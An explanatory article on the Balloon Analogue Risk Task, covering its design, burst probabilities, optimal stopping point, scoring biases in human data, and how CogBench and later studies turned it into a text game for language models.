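# Measuring Risk-Taking in Language Models with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task: the Game and Its Scores

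## What is the Balloon Analogue Risk Task?

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task, or BART, is a computer game that psychologists use to measure how much risk a person will take for a reward. The player pumps up a balloon, earns a little with every pump, and loses that balloon's earnings if it bursts. The game dates from 2002 and is now a standard laboratory measure of risk-taking. Researchers have recently begun giving it to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

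Researchers who study language models borrowed the balloon game because a typical benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with a common scoring rule, records how well a model does but reveals little about how it got there, including whether it gambled. Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) made this case in *CogBench*, using seven experiments from cognitive psychology that they rewrote as text. Two of the models they tested, LLaMA-2-70 and a version its developers had tuned for conversation, did equally well in the balloon game despite being at opposite extremes of risk-taking. Those models are long out of date, but the game is still in use. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) applies it to models whose weights anyone can download.

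### One balloon from start to finish

In the version for people, the screen shows a small balloon, a pump button and a collect button. Each click on the pump makes the balloon 0.3 cm larger and adds 5 cents to a temporary account. After three pumps without a burst, the temporary account holds 15 cents. Clicking "collect" moves that money to a permanent account, where later bursts can't affect it, and a new balloon appears. Clicking the pump again either adds another 5 cents or bursts the balloon. If it bursts, the player loses the 15 cents.

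Each pump adds the same amount of money but puts more at stake. The second pump risks 5 cents to win another 5 cents, while the forty-first risks two dollars for the same gain. The chance of a burst also rises as the balloon grows. In the Iowa Gambling Task, an older laboratory gamble, players draw cards from four decks and have to discover which decks lose money in the long run. Players of the balloon game don't have to discover which button is dangerous, so Saloner, Morgan and colleagues (2022) treat it as the more direct measure of readiness to take risks in *Relationship of the balloon analog risk task to neurocognitive impairment*.

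From here on the arithmetic counts in points, one for each pump, instead of cents.

### The design of 2002

Lejuez, Richards and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluation of a behavioral measure of risk taking*, tried the game on 86 people. Each player was given 90 balloons, 30 each of orange, yellow and blue. An orange balloon burst somewhere between its 1st and 8th pump, a yellow one between its 1st and 32nd, and a blue one between its 1st and 128th. The highest possible burst point of a balloon is its range, N, so the three ranges were 8, 32 and 128. The first 30 balloons came in mixed colours, followed by 20 of each colour in turn, according to PsyToolkit, an online library of psychology experiments that reproduces the procedure.

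Players knew how many balloons to expect and how much each pump was worth. The experimenters did not tell them the burst ranges or that balloons of different colours behaved differently, so they had to learn this from the bursts. De Groot (2020) notes in *Burst Beliefs* that every player faced the same set of burst points, so no one had luckier balloons.

The designers wanted to measure risk-taking propensity, a person's general tendency to pursue rewards that carry a chance of harm, using behaviour as well as questionnaires. In the 2002 study, people who pumped the balloon more also scored higher on sensation seeking and impulsivity and reported more addictive, unhealthy and unsafe behaviour. The game spread because of these results and has more than 1,900 citations, although researchers still dispute whether it measures a disposition.

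Most later studies dropped the orange and yellow balloons. Carl Lejuez, the psychologist who led the original work, recalls in *Aligning Data Collection with Multi-dimensional Construct Definitions* that they did so because the links between pumping and the other measures were clearest on the balloons with a range of 128. A common version today has 30 balloons, all with that range.

### The bursting rule

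The program settles each pump by a lottery. Picture a bag holding N tickets with the numbers 1 to N. Each pump draws one ticket and throws it away, and the balloon bursts when ticket number 1 comes out. On the first pump the chance of a burst is therefore 1/N. If the balloon survives, N − 1 tickets remain and the chance on the second pump is 1/(N − 1). In general, for a balloon that has survived i − 1 pumps, the chance that pump i bursts it is

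1/(N − i + 1).

For a blue balloon this gives 1/128 on the first pump, 1/127 on the second, 1/28 on the 101st and certainty on the 128th.

It is easy to conclude from these rising chances that late bursts are more common than early ones. They are not, because a balloon has to survive all the earlier pumps before it can burst late. Let X be the burst point, the pump on which a given balloon bursts. For an orange balloon to burst on its third pump, it must survive the first (a chance of 7/8), survive the second (6/7) and then burst (1/6). The product is 7/8 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 1/8, the same as the chance of a burst on the very first pump. The same cancelling happens for any range and any pump:

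P(X = i) = (N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × (N − i + 1)/(N − i + 2) × 1/(N − i + 1) = 1/N.

Every burst point from 1 to N is thus equally likely. Pleskac (2004) starts from this property to model the game in *Evaluating Cognitive Sequential Risk-Taking Models*. A program can get the same result by picking the burst point X at random before the first pump and bursting the balloon when the player reaches it. The average burst point is (N + 1)/2, or 64.5, 16.5 and 4.5 for the three colours, which papers usually give as 64, 16 and 4.

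An earlier version of this rule appears in the Devil Task, which the psychologist Paul Slovic ran in 1966. Each player had ten switches, nine of them safe and one a "disaster" switch. Players earned a spoonful of sweets for each safe switch they pulled and lost them all if they pulled the disaster switch. No switch could be pulled twice. This is the balloon lottery with N = 10, except that Slovic's players knew the odds.

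### The best stopping point

Suppose a player intends to make t pumps on a balloon and then collect. The plan works if the burst point lies beyond t. Of the N equally likely burst points, N − t do, so the plan succeeds with a chance of (N − t)/N and pays t points. Otherwise it pays nothing. On average, then, the player banks

t(N − t)/N

points per balloon. A small t nearly always succeeds and pays little; a large t pays well and seldom succeeds. Rearranging the formula shows where the balance lies:

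t(N − t)/N = N/4 − (t − N/2)²/N.

The squared term lowers the average score whenever t differs from N/2, so the best plan is to pump to half the range, which earns N/4 points on average. That means 64 pumps for an average of 32 points on a blue balloon, 16 pumps for 8 points on a yellow one, and 4 pumps for 2 points on an orange one. Half of all balloons burst under this plan, so it might seem reckless to an onlooker. Mata, Hau and colleagues (2012), in *DAT1 Polymorphism Is Associated with Risk Taking*, put the figure at about 15 bursts in a game of 30 balloons.

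Deciding one pump at a time gives the same answer. A player with 63 points on a blue balloon faces a burst chance of 1/65 on the next pump. Out of 65 such pumps, 64 would win a point each and one would lose 63, for a net gain of one point. With 64 points in the temporary account, the chance is 1/64, so 63 pumps would win a point each and one would lose 64. The next pump now loses points on average, mainly because the amount at stake has grown, although the chance of a burst is still below 2%.

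"Best" here means only the highest average. Someone who prefers a fairly dependable 20 points to a coin toss for 64 is not making a mistake by stopping early. The calculation also requires N, which the players in 2002 did not know.

The penalty is the same on both sides of N/2, so plans of t and N − t pumps earn the same on average. On a blue balloon, stopping at 28 and stopping at 100 both bring in an average of 21.9 points, though the first player bursts 22% of the balloons and the second 78%. A player who never pumps (t = 0) banks nothing, and neither does a player who never stops (t = N), because every balloon bursts. Two models with opposite attitudes to risk can therefore do equally well in the game, so points alone cannot distinguish them.

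People seldom play at these extremes. Among several hundred adults in Basel, Mata and colleagues found a few who pumped every balloon only once, the minimum in that version, or pumped every balloon until it burst. The researchers took this as a sign that these people were not engaged in the task and removed nine outliers from their main analysis.

### How people play

Most people stop too early to earn the most points. Players in the 2002 study averaged about 28 pumps on blue balloons, 11 on yellow and 3.5 on orange. Young and McCoy (2018), in *Variations on the balloon analogue risk task*, compared these averages with the best stopping points and found that players reached 44% of the best number of pumps on blue, 69% on yellow and more than 80% on orange. The last column below applies the formula to a player who stops at the observed average on every balloon.

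| Balloon | Range (N) | Best stopping point | Average points there | Average pumps in 2002 | Average points from stopping at that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 128 | 64 | 32 | 28 | 21.9 |
| Yellow | 32 | 16 | 8 | 11 | 7.2 |
| Orange | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.97 |

So players lose almost no points by being cautious on the orange balloons, but about a third of the possible points on the blue ones. The pump counts leave out balloons that burst, so they probably understate how many pumps players intended, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap of 36 pumps.

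Later studies on the largest range found similar averages. Young and McCoy cite averages of 35 and 26 pumps from two of them. The 259 adults whom Saloner and colleagues tested averaged 29.6. The 368 people in *Harshness and unpredictability during childhood* (Guzmán-Lavín, Figueroa and colleagues, 2025) averaged 40.3, with individual averages ranging from under 5 pumps to over 94. In the Basel study, where a pump earned one euro cent, players burst fewer than 10 of their 30 balloons on average and earned between €7.00 and €7.50. Pumping to 64 every time would have earned €9.60 on average.

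It is not entirely clear why people stop so early. Lejuez and colleagues attribute it to risk aversion. Young and McCoy point out that players fell furthest short on the blue balloons, where any single pump is least likely to cause a burst, which is odd if players were avoiding risk. Blue balloons also take the most clicking and the most time, so players may have just been saving themselves trouble. To test this, Young and McCoy had 114 students play one of two versions, one with manual pumping and one in which the balloon inflated by itself until the player stopped it. Players still stopped early when they didn't have to pump. They also stopped early in a second experiment, where every balloon took the same amount of time whatever the player did, so stopping early saved no time. Seeing a balloon pop immediately seemed to make players more careful, but this difference was negligible by the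 end of the session.

Ignorance of the rule may explain part of the gap. Pleskac reports that he and two colleagues fitted mathematical models to people's choices and found that players appeared to learn from each balloon but wrongly assume that every pump was equally likely to burst it. Mata and colleagues note that people also tend to pump more as the game goes on. This would be expected if players start out underestimating how many pumps a balloon can survive. A player who believes that a blue balloon can survive at most 56 pumps, and who stops at 28, is following the best strategy given that belief.

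## How is a person's play scored?

The pump averages from the 2002 study leave out every balloon that burst. Researchers can also average over all the balloons or count what the player earned. These scores measure different things and can rank the same players differently.

### Three scores from one game

Coda-Forno and colleagues include a short sample record in the instructions they wrote for language models. It covers five balloons:

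| Balloon | Pumps | Burst? | Points banked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | No | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | No | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | Yes | 0 |

The points score is the total in the last column, 10 points, or 2 per balloon. Coda-Forno and colleagues call this performance.

The average inflations score is the total number of pumps on all the balloons divided by the number of balloons, which here is (1 + 4 + 7 + 5 + 9)/5 = 5.2. Coda-Forno and colleagues report this score as a model's risk-taking.

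The adjusted average uses only the balloons that did not burst: (1 + 4 + 5)/3 = 3.3.

For a game of n balloons, of which m do not burst, the definitions are:

points score = total pumps on the m balloons that did not burst

average inflations = total pumps on all n balloons / n

adjusted average = total pumps on the m balloons that did not burst / m

It follows that

points per balloon = adjusted average × m/n.

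In the sample record this is 3.3 × 3/5 = 2.

The adjusted average is the usual score for human players. Millisecond, which sells software for psychological tests, includes all three scores in its balloon game's output but lists the adjusted average as the main result. Coda-Forno and colleagues dropped the adjusted average because some models never stopped pumping, which left no unburst balloons to average.

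### Does the last pump count?

From here on, the pump that bursts a balloon counts as an inflation, so a balloon that bursts on the 7th pump adds 7 to the total. Millisecond's software also counts every press of the pump button. Coda-Forno and colleagues seem to do the same, since they write of "inflation attempts".

Other researchers describe each balloon by its maximum number of successful pumps, as in *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*. A balloon with a maximum of 7 bursts on the 8th pump, so a researcher would record 7 pumps when counting only successes and 8 when counting every attempt.

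Counting the pump that bursts a balloon has no effect on points or on the adjusted average, since neither includes burst balloons. It does raise average inflations, by the share of balloons that burst. If a player aims for 64 pumps on every blue balloon, half the balloons burst and the difference is half a pump out of about 48. The effect is proportionally larger on orange balloons, where a player who aims for 4 pumps averages 3.25 inflations with the last pump included and 2.75 without it, a difference of 15%. Studies should therefore state which count they use.

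### What a burst hides

Both pump averages are meant to estimate a player's intended pumps, t, which is the number of pumps the player would make on a balloon if it did not burst first. The player need not have this number in mind from the start, since someone who decides one pump at a time would also have stopped at some point.

If a player collects after 40 pumps, they intended to pump 40 times. If the balloon bursts on the 40th pump, they could have intended any number of pumps from 40 to the maximum.

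Statisticians call such a value a censored observation. Young and McCoy give the example of a medical study that follows patients for ten years after surgery. The researchers know exactly how long a patient lived if the patient died in year six, but if a patient is still alive when the study ends, they know only that the patient lived at least ten years. In the balloon game, the cut-off is the burst point X, which varies from balloon to balloon, and the recorded number of pumps is the smaller of t and X.

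Average inflations treat the smaller number as if it were always the intention, so they come out too low. For a player with the same intention on every balloon, it is possible to calculate by how much. The player makes pump i only if the balloon has survived the i − 1 pumps before it. All N burst points are equally likely, so the chance of this is 1 − (i − 1)/N. Adding up these chances for pumps 1 to t gives the average number of inflations:

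t − (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (t − 1))/N = t − t(t − 1)/(2N).

With N = 128 and an intention of 64, the shortfall is 64 × 63/256 = 15.75, which leaves an average of 48.25 inflations. The table gives the result for other intentions on a blue balloon.

| Intended pumps on every balloon | Share of balloons that burst | Average inflations | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 15.1 | 0.9 |
| 32 | 25% | 28.1 | 3.9 |
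| 64 | 50% | 48.25 | 15.75 |
| 96 | 75% | 60.4 | 35.6 |

Doubling the intended number of pumps roughly quadruples the shortfall, so the score is nearly right for cautious players and far too low for bold ones. De Groot observes the same thing and considers the average over all balloons poorly suited to measuring a person's propensity to take risks.

These figures depend on the original game's bursting rule, and some versions use a different one. *Adaptations of the balloon analog risk task for neuroimaging settings*, a review of studies that record brain activity during the game, counts 57 that used the original rule and six in which every pump was equally likely to burst the balloon. Under any rule, a burst prevents us from seeing how many times the player intended to pump, but the size of the shortfall depends on the rule.

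### Why the designers left out burst balloons

The shortfall grows with the number of pumps a player intends, so it shrinks the differences between players' scores. Two people who intend 64 and 96 pumps differ by 32, but their average pump counts differ by only about 12. That is a serious loss for a test meant to detect differences between people, so Lejuez and colleagues proposed the adjusted average, which uses only the balloons on which the player chose to stop.

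Later researchers give much the same reason. According to *Polygenic contributions to performance on the Balloon Analogue Risk Task*, a genetic study, explosions "artificially restrict the range of pumping". *The CogBIAS longitudinal study protocol*, a plan for research on adolescents, notes that most players will burst balloons with a very low burst point. If a balloon bursts on the third pump, a player who meant to stop at 20 and one who meant to stop at 90 both get a 3. That score gives almost no information about either player, but it lowers both their averages.

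Luck can also distort the scores. Suppose the program draws new burst points for each player, and everyone intends to pump each of 30 blue balloons 64 times. Their average number of pumps per balloon will still vary, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, because some players' balloons burst later than others'. Lejuez and colleagues avoided this by giving everyone the same burst points.

The adjusted average solves all of these problems for a player who always intends to pump t times. Every balloon that survives has exactly t pumps, so the average over those balloons is t, whether t is 64 or 96. Explosions leave fewer balloons to average but do not change the result, as long as at least one balloon survives.

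### When intentions vary

Real players are less consistent. They tend to pump more as the game goes on, and they may become more careful after a burst. When the number of pumps a player intends varies from balloon to balloon, the adjusted average is also too low.

Consider a player who intends 32 pumps on half the blue balloons and 96 on the other half. The true average intention is 64. Out of 80 balloons, the player means to pump 40 of them 32 times. A quarter of these burst and 30 survive. The player means to pump the other 40 balloons 96 times. Three quarters of these burst and only 10 survive. The adjusted average is then

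(30 × 32 + 10 × 96)/40 = 48.

This is 16 pumps below the true average because of selection bias. The player intended half of the attempts to be bold, but bold attempts are only a quarter of the balloons in the score, since they burst more often and the score leaves out burst balloons. Average inflations are lower still at 44.25 overall, with 28.125 on the cautious balloons and 60.375 on the bold ones.

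Pleskac, Wallsten and colleagues (2008), in *Development of an Automatic Response Mode to Improve the Clinical Utility*, proved that the adjusted average is biased. Young and McCoy, citing their work, explain that both this score and average inflations are biased downwards, because the adjusted average treats burst balloons as missing at random and average inflations treats the burst point as the player's intended stopping point. To fix this, Pleskac and colleagues had players state how many pumps they wanted before the balloon inflated, so that a burst could no longer hide this. Researchers who use that version, as in *Examining the reliability and validity of two versions*, can safely average over all balloons, but the result is an average of intended pumps and is not comparable with average inflations from the ordinary game.

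A short calculation gives the size of the bias in the adjusted average. An intention of t survives with a chance of (N − t)/N, so each intention counts in proportion to N − t. If a player's intentions have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then over many balloons the adjusted average approaches

μ − σ²/(N − μ).

In the example μ is 64 and σ is 32, so the bias is 32²/64 = 16 pumps, as before. For a player with the same average and a standard deviation of 10, it is only 1.6 pumps. The corresponding formula for average inflations is

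μ − (μ² + σ² − μ)/(2N),

which is well below μ even when σ is zero.

De Groot concludes that the adjusted average is biased in the same direction as the average over all balloons, but to a lesser extent. Under the two formulas, this is true for anyone who plays fairly steadily. But for a player with an average intention of 64 pumps on a blue balloon, the adjusted average becomes the worse of the two once the standard deviation exceeds about 37 pumps, as it does for the last player in the table below.

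| Intended pumps on a blue balloon | True average intention | Share burst | Adjusted average | Average inflations | Points per balloon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 48 | 48 | 37.5% | 48 | 39.2 | 30 |
| Always 64 | 64 | 50% | 64 | 48.25 | 32 |
| 32 or 96, equally often | 64 | 50% | 48 | 44.25 | 24 |
| 24 or 104, equally often | 64 | 50% | 39 | 42 | 19.5 |

The player who alternates between 24 and 104 intends 16 more pumps on average than the one who always stops at 48, and bursts more balloons, but the adjusted average makes the alternating player look more cautious. Average inflations put the two in the right order, although both numbers are too low. Few people are likely to swing this widely from one balloon to the next, so the adjusted average remains the better choice for most human data. A person or program that does swing between extremes needs a different score.

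The table also shows why it helps to know how many balloons burst. A player who always intends 48 pumps has the same adjusted average as one who alternates between 32 and 96, but the first bursts 37.5% of the balloons and the second 50%. Young and McCoy warn against assuming that pump counts and burst rates go together, since an erratic player can burst more balloons than a steady one with a similar average.

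Another problem with leaving out burst balloons, raised by Coon and Lee (2021) in *A Bayesian method for measuring risk propensity*, is that the adjusted average discards evidence of boldness. A burst on the 100th pump, for example, is good evidence because it proves that the player was willing to make at least 100 pumps. Two players might each collect 30 points from each of 20 balloons and burst another 10, one after 15 pumps on average and the other after 80. Both have an adjusted average of 30 and a total of 600 points, although the second player was clearly prepared to go much further on some balloons. Their average inflations, which count all 30 balloons, are 25 and 46.7.

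### The size of the bias in an experiment

Young and McCoy's comparison of manual and self-inflating balloons also gives an idea of how much this matters. Each student played 250 balloons in 25 sets of ten. The colour changed with every set to signal that the balloons might burst earlier or later. The balloons came in five thicknesses, and the students had to learn by trial and error how far they could inflate each one.

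The researchers measured each balloon's size when the player collected. One pump added 100 units and no balloon could grow beyond 3,400 units, so a manual player could make at most 34 pumps. The researchers did not use the standard bursting rule, so the formulas above do not apply directly. Bursts still hid the players' intentions in the same way.

They then analysed the same games in two ways. The standard analysis left out the burst balloons, as the adjusted average does. The other, a censored regression, kept them and treated the number of pumps at each burst as the minimum the player had intended.

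| | Bursts kept as minimums | Bursts left out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated size at collection | 845 units | 699 units |
| 95% interval for that size | 796 to 880 | 672 to 728 |
| Size on the thickest balloons relative to the thinnest | 3.2 times | 4.1 times |
| Standard deviation between players (95% interval, logarithmic scale) | 0.24 to 0.31 | 0.19 to 0.24 |

Leaving out the bursts lowered the estimate by 146 units, or 17%. This is about one and a half pumps out of the eight or nine that the typical player intended. The two intervals do not overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

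The standard analysis also made players look more sensitive to balloon thickness than they were. In that analysis, players appeared to let the thickest balloons grow to about four times the size of the thinnest, but the better estimate is about three times.

As the last row shows, leaving out burst balloons made the differences between people look smaller in Young and McCoy's data, because the boldest attempts were the most likely to be excluded. Lejuez and colleagues had left out burst balloons to preserve those differences. The adjusted average may still preserve them better than average inflations do, but this experiment did not test that.

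The adjusted average, which leaves out bursts, can also understate differences between groups. Students who pumped by hand burst 36% of their balloons, against 27% for those whose balloons inflated automatically. When bursts are counted as minimums, the manual group collected at 871 units and the automatic group at 821, a gap of about 6%. Leaving bursts out shrinks the gap to about 2%, going by the midpoint of the estimate. Neither gap is clearly different from zero, so the choice of score doesn't change this experiment's conclusion. But leaving bursts out could shrink a real effect in the same way. If a drug or a change of instructions makes players bolder, they will also burst more balloons, and the adjusted average will hide part of the change.

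The 17% does not apply directly to the standard game, which has a different bursting rule and mix of balloons. One of the earlier studies that Young and McCoy cite allows a rough check. Its players had an adjusted average of 35 pumps and burst 31% of their balloons. Under the standard rule, a player who intends t pumps has a t/N chance of bursting the balloon, so the share of balloons that burst should be close to the average number of intended pumps divided by N. If N was the usual 128 in that study, a share of 31% implies that players intended about 40 pumps on average, 5 more than the adjusted average.

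Forty pumps is still far below the best stopping point of 64. Young and McCoy also found that players collected much too early on the thickest balloons, even when the analysis accounted for bursts.

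## How is the game turned into text for a language model?

People play the balloon game with a picture and two buttons. For CogBench, Coda-Forno and colleagues wrote a program that runs the game entirely as text. The program gives the model a prompt, meaning a text to continue, and reads the model's choice from the continuation. Each pump is a separate choice, so the model may have to answer dozens of questions about one balloon. The researchers did not train the models on the game, so anything a model learned about the balloons while playing had to come from the prompt.

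Coda-Forno and colleagues give the prompt and the settings in the appendix to their preprint, which covers 35 models. They tested 40 models for the final version.

### The settings

The letters A, B and C replace the three colours, and the ranges are still 8, 32 and 128. The researchers assigned the letters to the ranges at random, so A could stand for any of the three. With a fixed assignment, a model biased towards one letter would have looked bolder or more cautious on one range than on the others.

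The game has ten balloons of each type, 30 in all. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that they reduced the number from 15 of each type, but the 2002 game had 30 of each, so a model gets a third as many balloons as the original players did. They did this because some models could take in very little text at once. The smallest limits in their list were about 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Each earlier balloon adds a line of perhaps 25 to 30 tokens. By the last balloon of a 90-balloon game, the record of the previous 89 would not have fitted, while in a 30-balloon game the record of the previous 29 takes well under 1,000 tokens.

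Each model played the game ten times at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects a model's answers. At zero the model always gives its most probable answer, so the same prompt should get the same answer. The runs differ only because the program shuffles the letters and draws new balloons. The prompt for the first balloon has no earlier results to list, so it can vary only in the balloon's letter. Across a model's ten runs there are therefore at most three different opening prompts, which makes ten runs much less informative than ten human players.

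Temperature zero also hides how strongly a model favors an answer. A model that gives "inflate" a probability of 51% and one that gives it 99% both inflate every time. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* avoids this in its text version of the game by using the probabilities of the possible answers.

The answer in CogBench can be only one token long. The prompt ends partway through the reply, after the word "Option", and the model adds a 1 or a 0. This suits models that only continue text and have had no training in conversation, but it leaves no room to write out any reasoning before choosing. Coda-Forno and colleagues asked five models to reason first, in replies of up to 300 tokens, in two of the other experiments. They didn't do this for the balloon game, partly because some models didn't follow the required format once they could write freely.

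### The wording of the prompt

The prompt begins with the usual rules. Each successful inflation earns one point, and there are ten balloons each of types A, B and C. The only rule given about stopping is that the player can then earn no more points from that balloon. The goal is to earn as many points as possible over all 30 balloons.

The prompt then lists each earlier balloon on its own line, with its number and letter, how many times the player inflated it, the points it earned and whether it exploded. The five-balloon sample record used earlier to compare the scores comes from these lines. The prompt ends with a question that identifies the current balloon by number and letter and offers two options, 1 for "skip" and 0 for "inflate".

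At the start, the prompt mentions three different balloons, a hint that the players in 2002 did not get. It leaves out the ranges, how the types differ, and the fact that the chance of a burst rises with every pump.

Some of the wording is easy to misread. The goal is first given as collecting as many points as possible "without popping the balloon". The best plan for earning points bursts half the balloons, so a model that took this phrase literally would earn fewer points. "Skip" is also an odd name for collecting one's winnings. The rules never state outright that stopping banks the points. A reader can work this out from earlier balloons that kept their points, but on the first balloon "skip" could just as well mean passing the balloon over.

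The answer digits could also skew the scores. Coda-Forno and colleagues shuffled the balloon letters to guard against bias, but they do not mention shuffling the two answers. A model that tends to write 1 after the word "Option", whatever the question, will look cautious.

The researchers record the points and the number of inflation attempts in each game. They average each over a model's ten runs and rescale the averages into human-normalised scores, on which a random player gets 0 and the average person gets 1. Both scores combine the three ranges, so the ten balloons with a range of 128 dominate. A player who followed the best plan would earn 420 points a game on average, 320 of them from those ten balloons.

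### The missing pump count

The printed question does not include the number of times the player has already inflated the current balloon. A human player can always see roughly how big the balloon is. In the version described in the *Data Collection Worksheet* from PhenX Toolkit, a library of standard research protocols, the screen also shows the money earned so far on the current balloon.

A player needs this information to choose well. On a balloon with a range of 8, the first pump has a 1 in 8 chance of a burst and puts no points at stake. After five successful pumps, the next has a 1 in 3 chance of a burst and puts five points at stake. Pumping makes sense in the first case and stopping in the second, but the two situations look identical without a count. A player also cannot reliably follow a plan such as "stop after four pumps" without knowing how many pumps have gone by.

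It is unclear whether the models had to play without a count of their pumps, because the printed example fits more than one procedure. It may show the first decision on a new balloon, when there are no pumps to report. The program might then have left the model's answers in the prompt, so the model could have counted them. Coda-Forno and colleagues do something similar in another experiment, a space-travel game in which the model picks a planet and then an alien to trade with. The prompt for the second choice still contains the first answer. But the program might instead have repeated the printed question word for word before every pump.

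The example also contains a mistake, so it may not be an exact copy of what the models received. The record lists balloon 5 as having exploded after nine pumps, but the question that follows is about what to do with balloon 5. Either the record has one line too many or the question should be about balloon 6. The program may instead have kept a line for the balloon in play and updated it after every pump, which would have given the models the number of pumps so far, but then the line should not describe the balloon as having exploded.

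If the program repeated the question unchanged, a model at temperature zero should have given the same answer before every pump, so only all-or-nothing play was possible. If the prompt included a count of pumps, all-or-nothing play needs another explanation.

*mini-psych-agent* (Cao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) turned 25 psychological tasks into text environments for current models. Its balloon game has 30 balloons and shows the model the points pending on the current balloon. Each pump adds one point, so the pending points equal the number of pumps so far.

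### The human transcripts in Psych-101

A second text version of the game comes from Psych-101, a collection of written-out psychological experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used this collection to train a language model, Centaur, to predict human behaviour. The balloon data in Psych-101 come from 1,331 people who made 1,496,974 choices, or about 1,125 each. The table compares the printed example from this dataset with CogBench's prompt.

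| | CogBench prompt | Psych-101 transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the choices | The model | A person, in an earlier experiment |
| To pump | Answer 0, "inflate" | Press H |
| To stop | Answer 1, "skip" | Press W |
| Effect of stopping | Left for the reader to infer | Stated: the player collects the points |
| Warning about bursts | Each inflation carries a risk | The balloon will explode at some point |
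| Earlier balloons | One line each, with a total | Every key press, then the outcome |
| Pumps on the current balloon | Not in the printed question | One mark for each pump |

The keys H and W are arbitrary, so they are less likely to favour one answer than the digits 0 and 1. Those digits often stand for "no" and "yes", and CogBench uses 0 for the more active choice.

Psych-101 also gives a stronger warning that a balloon "will explode" at some point, so a player can work out that never stopping earns nothing. CogBench's rules mention only a risk, so a player could believe that some balloons never burst and keep pumping in the hope of finding one.

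Psych-101 shows each pump as a separate mark, so the reader has to count the marks to know the number of pumps. In the printed example, the person collected 60 points from the second balloon, which appears as 60 identical marks followed by a W. A model that miscounts a long row of marks will misjudge how many points are at stake. The same dataset handles this better in its transcripts of the Columbia Card Task, which give the running score after every card. In that task, players turn over cards for points until they stop or hit a loss card.

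Researchers also use the two formats for different purposes. In CogBench, the model plays its own game, and its choices affect the outcome. Centaur receives the record of a person's game up to some point, and Binz and colleagues score how well it predicts the person's next key press. After each prediction, the transcript continues with what the person actually did.

A model can predict key presses well in this format and still play badly. On the balloon that earned 60 points, a model that always predicted another pump would be correct on 60 of the 61 key presses, but it would burst every balloon if it played that way.

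Cao and colleagues make a broader version of this criticism. A replayed transcript keeps returning the model to the person's history, so the model never has to recover from its own unusual choices and may have to continue from a position it would not have reached. For instance, a model that would have collected after 5 pumps still has to choose what to do after 50. Cao and colleagues tested how often models' choices differed from a transcript's by replaying fixed sequences of choices, produced by neural networks trained on human play, to two models in four tasks. On average, the models' choices differed from the replayed ones between 43% and 53% of the time, depending on how much history they received. CogBench's live format is therefore better suited to finding out how a model itself plays.

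### What changes from the human game

Even a well-written prompt leaves out much of what people experience, such as watching the balloon grow. In the 2002 version, 64 pumps would have added about 19 cm to the balloon, and people may well become nervous as it fills the screen. The text version shows this growth only as a count, and CogBench's prompt may not have included one.

The text version also removes the physical effort of clicking, so a wish to avoid it can't explain caution in a language model. But researchers must run another question for each pump. The best plan takes about 650 answers per game, while skipping every balloon takes only 30.

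The models in CogBench play for points they cannot spend, and they are instructed to make the total as large as possible. Given that instruction, stopping early could reflect a preference for safety, but it could just as easily be a mistake about which plan earns the most.

The model also has an exact written record of earlier balloons, where a person has to rely on memory. On the 30th balloon, it can look up each of the previous 29. The record is still incomplete, because a player who collects from a balloon never sees when it would have burst. Collecting after four pumps shows only that the balloon survived four, so a player who always stops early learns little about how many pumps the balloons can take.

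A model can play differently depending on how much of the record it receives. Cao and colleagues compared models that received only the current situation with models that also received some history, such as the full record, the last six entries or a summary. They scored each model's choices by how likely a human player would be to make them, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is the average person. Across 23 tasks, the average score rose from 0.66 without history to 0.89 with it.

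The researchers could measure how predictable the choices were for two of the three models. In those two, more predictable choices accounted for between 76% and 95% of that improvement with three of the four kinds of history, so the improvement does not mean the models had become much more like people. These figures are averages over many tasks, and the effect in the balloon game may differ. The results still suggest that CogBench's one-line summaries affect its scores, and that a longer or shorter record might have produced different play.

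Finally, large models may have learned about the game in training. Their training data is likely to include the 2002 study and the many papers that cite it, along with the ranges, the best stopping points and the average human scores. Coda-Forno and colleagues point out that a program generates many of their experiments afresh, which makes it hard to prepare for the benchmark by training on its questions. This keeps a model from memorising where a particular balloon will burst, but the model could still recognise the game and recall how it works.

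The sample record shows how much such knowledge could help. Two type A balloons burst, on the 7th and 9th pumps. Someone new to the game can conclude only that type A sometimes bursts early. A player who remembers the ranges 8, 32 and 128 can rule out 8, because one balloon lasted longer. Two such early bursts are also about 16 times as likely with a range of 32 as with a range of 128. After three type A balloons, this player has good reason to stop at 16 pumps from then on. A model could also copy the human averages it has read about, and its score would then reflect the published literature more than any attitude to risk of its own.

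Comparisons with people are also difficult because the people in these studies played on a screen, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they collected no human data on their text version. Without such data, it is hard to tell how much of a gap between human and model scores comes from the players and how much from the change of format.

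## What did language models do, and why did so many go to an extreme?

In the balloon game, the language models in CogBench tended either to take no risk at all or to keep inflating until the balloon burst. Coda-Forno and colleagues tested 35 models for the preprint and 40 for the final version, all from 2024 or earlier. The results are dated, but anyone who gives the game to a newer model needs to know what caused them.

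### Nothing or everything

The preprint discusses seven well-known models in detail. Two of them, GPT-4 and Claude-1, reached human level in five of the six experiments that had a performance score. None of the seven did well in the sixth, the balloon game. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that the models "either never take any risks at all or always risk everything". They do not report how many of the 35 models did each.

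Followed strictly, both extremes earn nothing. Over CogBench's 30 balloons, the best plan averages 420 points, and a person who stopped at the 2002 averages would earn about 310. Even a player who tossed a coin before every pump would earn about 25, from a point or two on some balloons.

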